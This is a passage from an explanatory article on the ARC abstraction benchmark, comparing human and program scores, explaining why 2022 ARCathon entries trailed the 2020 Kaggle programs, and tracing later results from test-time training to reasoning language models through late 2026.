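On the other hand, some crowd workers may not have tried very hard. For *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, researchers at the Santa Fe Institute excluded 67 of 482 participants because they failed very easy tasks or gave empty or nonsensical explanations. The researchers noted that pretending to fail a task was always faster than trying to solve it. The remaining 415 people solved about 91 percent of the test grids, but the tasks were deliberately simpler than Chollet's.

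### Average people, the best people and groups

The gap between people and programs depends on which people we mean. The fairest comparison with average people uses the public evaluation set, where crowd workers solved 64.2 percent of the tasks and the two ARCathon programs that tied for fourth place solved about 6 percent. Nobody has measured how average people do on the hidden tasks, but they would probably score below 64 percent, since those tasks seem to be harder, at least for programs.

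The gap is larger for very good solvers. The two testers scored 91 and 92 percentage points higher than Hodel's program on the same 100 tasks.

Individual scores vary widely around the average. If all participants had been equally able and all evaluation tasks equally hard, about 11 percent of people would have solved all five of their tasks, and fewer than 1 percent would have solved none. LeGris and colleagues instead found that 33.8 percent solved every task they tried and 16.7 percent solved none. People who dropped out early inflate both figures, because someone who tries fewer tasks is more likely to solve all or none of them. But the spread was similar on the training tasks, where far fewer people dropped out.

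A group does better than its average member because only one member has to solve each task. If one person in four can solve a task, the chance that at least one of ten people solves it is 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 94 percent. This is how crowd workers who solved 64 or 76 percent on average could collectively solve 790 of the 800 tasks.

The study's results table labels this collective score "best", which a reader could mistake for the best participant's score. The score shows that ordinary people can, between them, solve nearly every public task. Because no participant attempted more than a handful of tasks, it doesn't show that one ordinary person could solve nearly all of them.

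We should compare a group of people with a group of programs. The winner of the 2020 Kaggle contest solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks, but *ARC-AGI-2* reports that 49 percent were solved by at least one team. It is not known how many hidden tasks the ARCathon entries solved between them.

### Why the 2020 programs scored higher

ARC Prize gives the 2020 winner, who competed as "icecuber", a score of 20 percent. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* gives 21 percent for the winner and 19 percent for second place. The one-point difference in the winner's score may be due to rounding.

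Combining the two programs raised the score to about 31 percent, which according to Chollet was still the record in April 2023. Swico had reported a record of 29 percent in September 2022. That score probably also came from a combination of programs, since no single program in the 2020 contest scored above 21 percent.

Lab42 had hoped to raise the record to 42 percent. Instead, the best ARCathon entry solved less than a third as many tasks as the best program had two years earlier.

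Both contests used the same 100 secret tasks, so harder tasks cannot explain the difference in scores. Ferré, an entrant, presumed the tasks were the same, and Chollet, who made them, confirms it in *ARC-AGI-2*. The paper also lists a score of 17 percent for the 2020 winning program on the other 100 secret tasks, the semi-private set, so the program's result didn't depend on a lucky match with one set.

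Scoring doesn't explain the gap either, since the 2020 contest also allowed three predictions per test grid. One contest might have counted test grids separately while the other counted whole tasks, but this would make little difference if the hidden tasks resemble the public ones. Only 35 of the 800 public tasks have more than one test grid.

A difference in computing time is harder to rule out, because Lab42's limits are unknown. But Chollet and colleagues describe the search methods of 2020 as simple and needing relatively little computing power. Davoser Zeitung reported that Hodel and Lab42 passed 30 percent soon after the contest by combining existing programs, which also suggests that Lab42's test had not become much harder. The newspaper doesn't name those programs, but the best ones available at the time were from 2020.

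Entrants could probably have obtained the 2020 code. The Santa Fe researchers downloaded both leading programs from GitHub, a code-sharing website, so the programs were public by spring 2023 and probably well before the ARCathon. An unchanged copy of the 2020 winner should have solved about 20 hidden tasks and won easily. The best entry solved 6, so we can infer that no ranked entry contained a working copy.

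The conditions that Swico printed don't mention existing code, so it is unclear whether the rules prohibited copying it. Lab42 said it wanted new approaches from people without preconceptions, which may have discouraged copying even if the rules allowed it.

The most likely explanation is that the ARCathon teams mostly started from scratch and their programs were less developed. The Kaggle winner's program had 142 hand-written grid operations, according to *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, while an early version of the Vanderbilt program had 52. Ferré's program took a different approach but was still limited in what it could describe. The number of operations isn't the only factor, but a program that searches through combinations of operations can find only rules that those operations can express.

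The number of teams probably also mattered. *ARC-AGI-3* counts 913 teams in the Kaggle contest, almost eight times the 118 in the ARCathon, and a larger contest is more likely to include an exceptionally good team. This is an inference from the sizes of the two contests, and there is no direct evidence that the ARCathon lacked strong teams.

### Was deep learning unsuited to ARC?

Lab42 thought deep learning, which means training neural networks, was the wrong approach to ARC. According to Swico, common deep-learning methods need millions of examples, while an ARC task offers only a few. They also need new problems to resemble the ones they were trained on, but each ARC task has its own rule.

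The results available in 2022 supported this view. Chollet and colleagues report that no deep-learning program scored above 1 percent in the 2020 contest. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, solved none of the public evaluation tasks when researchers asked it directly for the answers. Even GPT-4, a much stronger model from 2023, got about 19 percent of the test grids right on the simpler tasks in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, compared with about 51 percent for the 2020 Kaggle winner.

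But the low ARCathon scores added little to this evidence, because neither of the two documented entries relied on deep learning and Hodel's method is unknown. The early failures of neural networks showed that existing ways of using them didn't work, but couldn't rule out others.

### What later programs achieved

Within a year of the first ARCathon, a team using neural networks had reached the level of the best combined programs from 2020.

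| Date | Program | Main method | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Kaggle winner | Program search | 20–21% | Hidden |
| 2022 | Hodel | Not known | 6% | Hidden |
| 2023 | MindsAI | Neural network trained further on each task | 30% | Hidden |
| 2023 | Team SM | Not known | 30% | Hidden |
| 2024 | The ARChitects | Neural network trained further on each task | 53.5% | Hidden |
| Late 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview | Reasoning language model | 76% and 88% | Semi-private |
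| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 and others | Reasoning language models | 98.5% | Semi-private |

MindsAI and Team SM shared first place in the second ARCathon. ARC Prize lists both at 30 percent, while Chollet and colleagues report 33 percent for MindsAI at the end of 2023. The scores may differ because the team improved its program after the deadline. MindsAI pioneered test-time training on ARC, in which a neural network continues to learn during the test.

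The ARChitects, the prize-winning team of 2024, used the same idea. They started with a language model of about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns. For each hidden task, their program made many variations of the demonstration pairs and trained the model on them, producing a slightly different model for each task. That model then predicted the test output without writing a program first. The team preferred answers that stayed the same when it varied the task, since a model that has found the real rule should still apply it correctly when, for example, the grid is rotated.

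This result is easy to compare with the ARCathon scores because both contests used the same 100 hidden tasks. The ARChitects had one fewer attempt per test grid and had to finish within the 2024 contest's 12-hour limit. The best program search in that contest, by Agnis Liukis, reached 40 percent. The ARChitects also scored 56 percent on the semi-private tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, so they had not merely tuned their program to the hidden ones.

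Lab42 was still right about part of the problem. In 2024, no program that predicted the output grids directly scored above 11 percent without further training on each task. The successful networks also needed far more examples than Chollet had published, so researchers generated more, including one collection of 400,000 ARC-like tasks. Hodel contributed a program that can produce unlimited new examples of the 400 public training tasks.

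Large language models then improved through reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try an idea and correct it without changing its parameters. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76 percent at an estimated $200 per task and 88 percent at $20,000 per task. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a score of 89 percent at 2 cents per task for this Chinese model from July 2026.

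ARC Prize's *Results*, updated to 20 November 2026, lists 98.5 percent as the best verified score on ARC-AGI-1, shared by OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and several of Google's Gemini 4 models. So many models have exactly this score that the remaining tasks may be ambiguous or contain mistakes, though this is a guess.

These models were tested on the semi-private tasks, so we can't directly compare their scores with Hodel's 6 percent or the two testers' 97 and 98 percent. But the semi-private and hidden sets seem to be about equally hard. The 2020 Kaggle winner did slightly worse on the semi-private tasks than on the hidden ones, and the ARChitects did slightly better. A difference of a few points between the sets can't explain a rise from 6 to 98.5 percent.

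Training data could explain more of it. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers have probably trained leading models on large numbers of ARC-like tasks, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A model trained on millions of similar puzzles has less to work out on a new one, so the same score shows less intelligence under Chollet's definition.

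Practice on ARC's grid puzzles is a less convincing explanation for the results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. Its designers required each game to be unlike the others and unlike existing video games. Leading models scored below 1 percent in March 2026, but ARC Prize lists a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 in November. Developers may have trained their models on similar games in the meantime, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from practice.

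Deep learning and program search can also be combined. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which copies of a language model write programs to transform the grids, test them and revise the answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks in twelve hours, using four graphics processors and no internet connection. The 2020 Kaggle winner, which searched through combinations of hand-written operations, scored 1.6 percent on a different selection of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.
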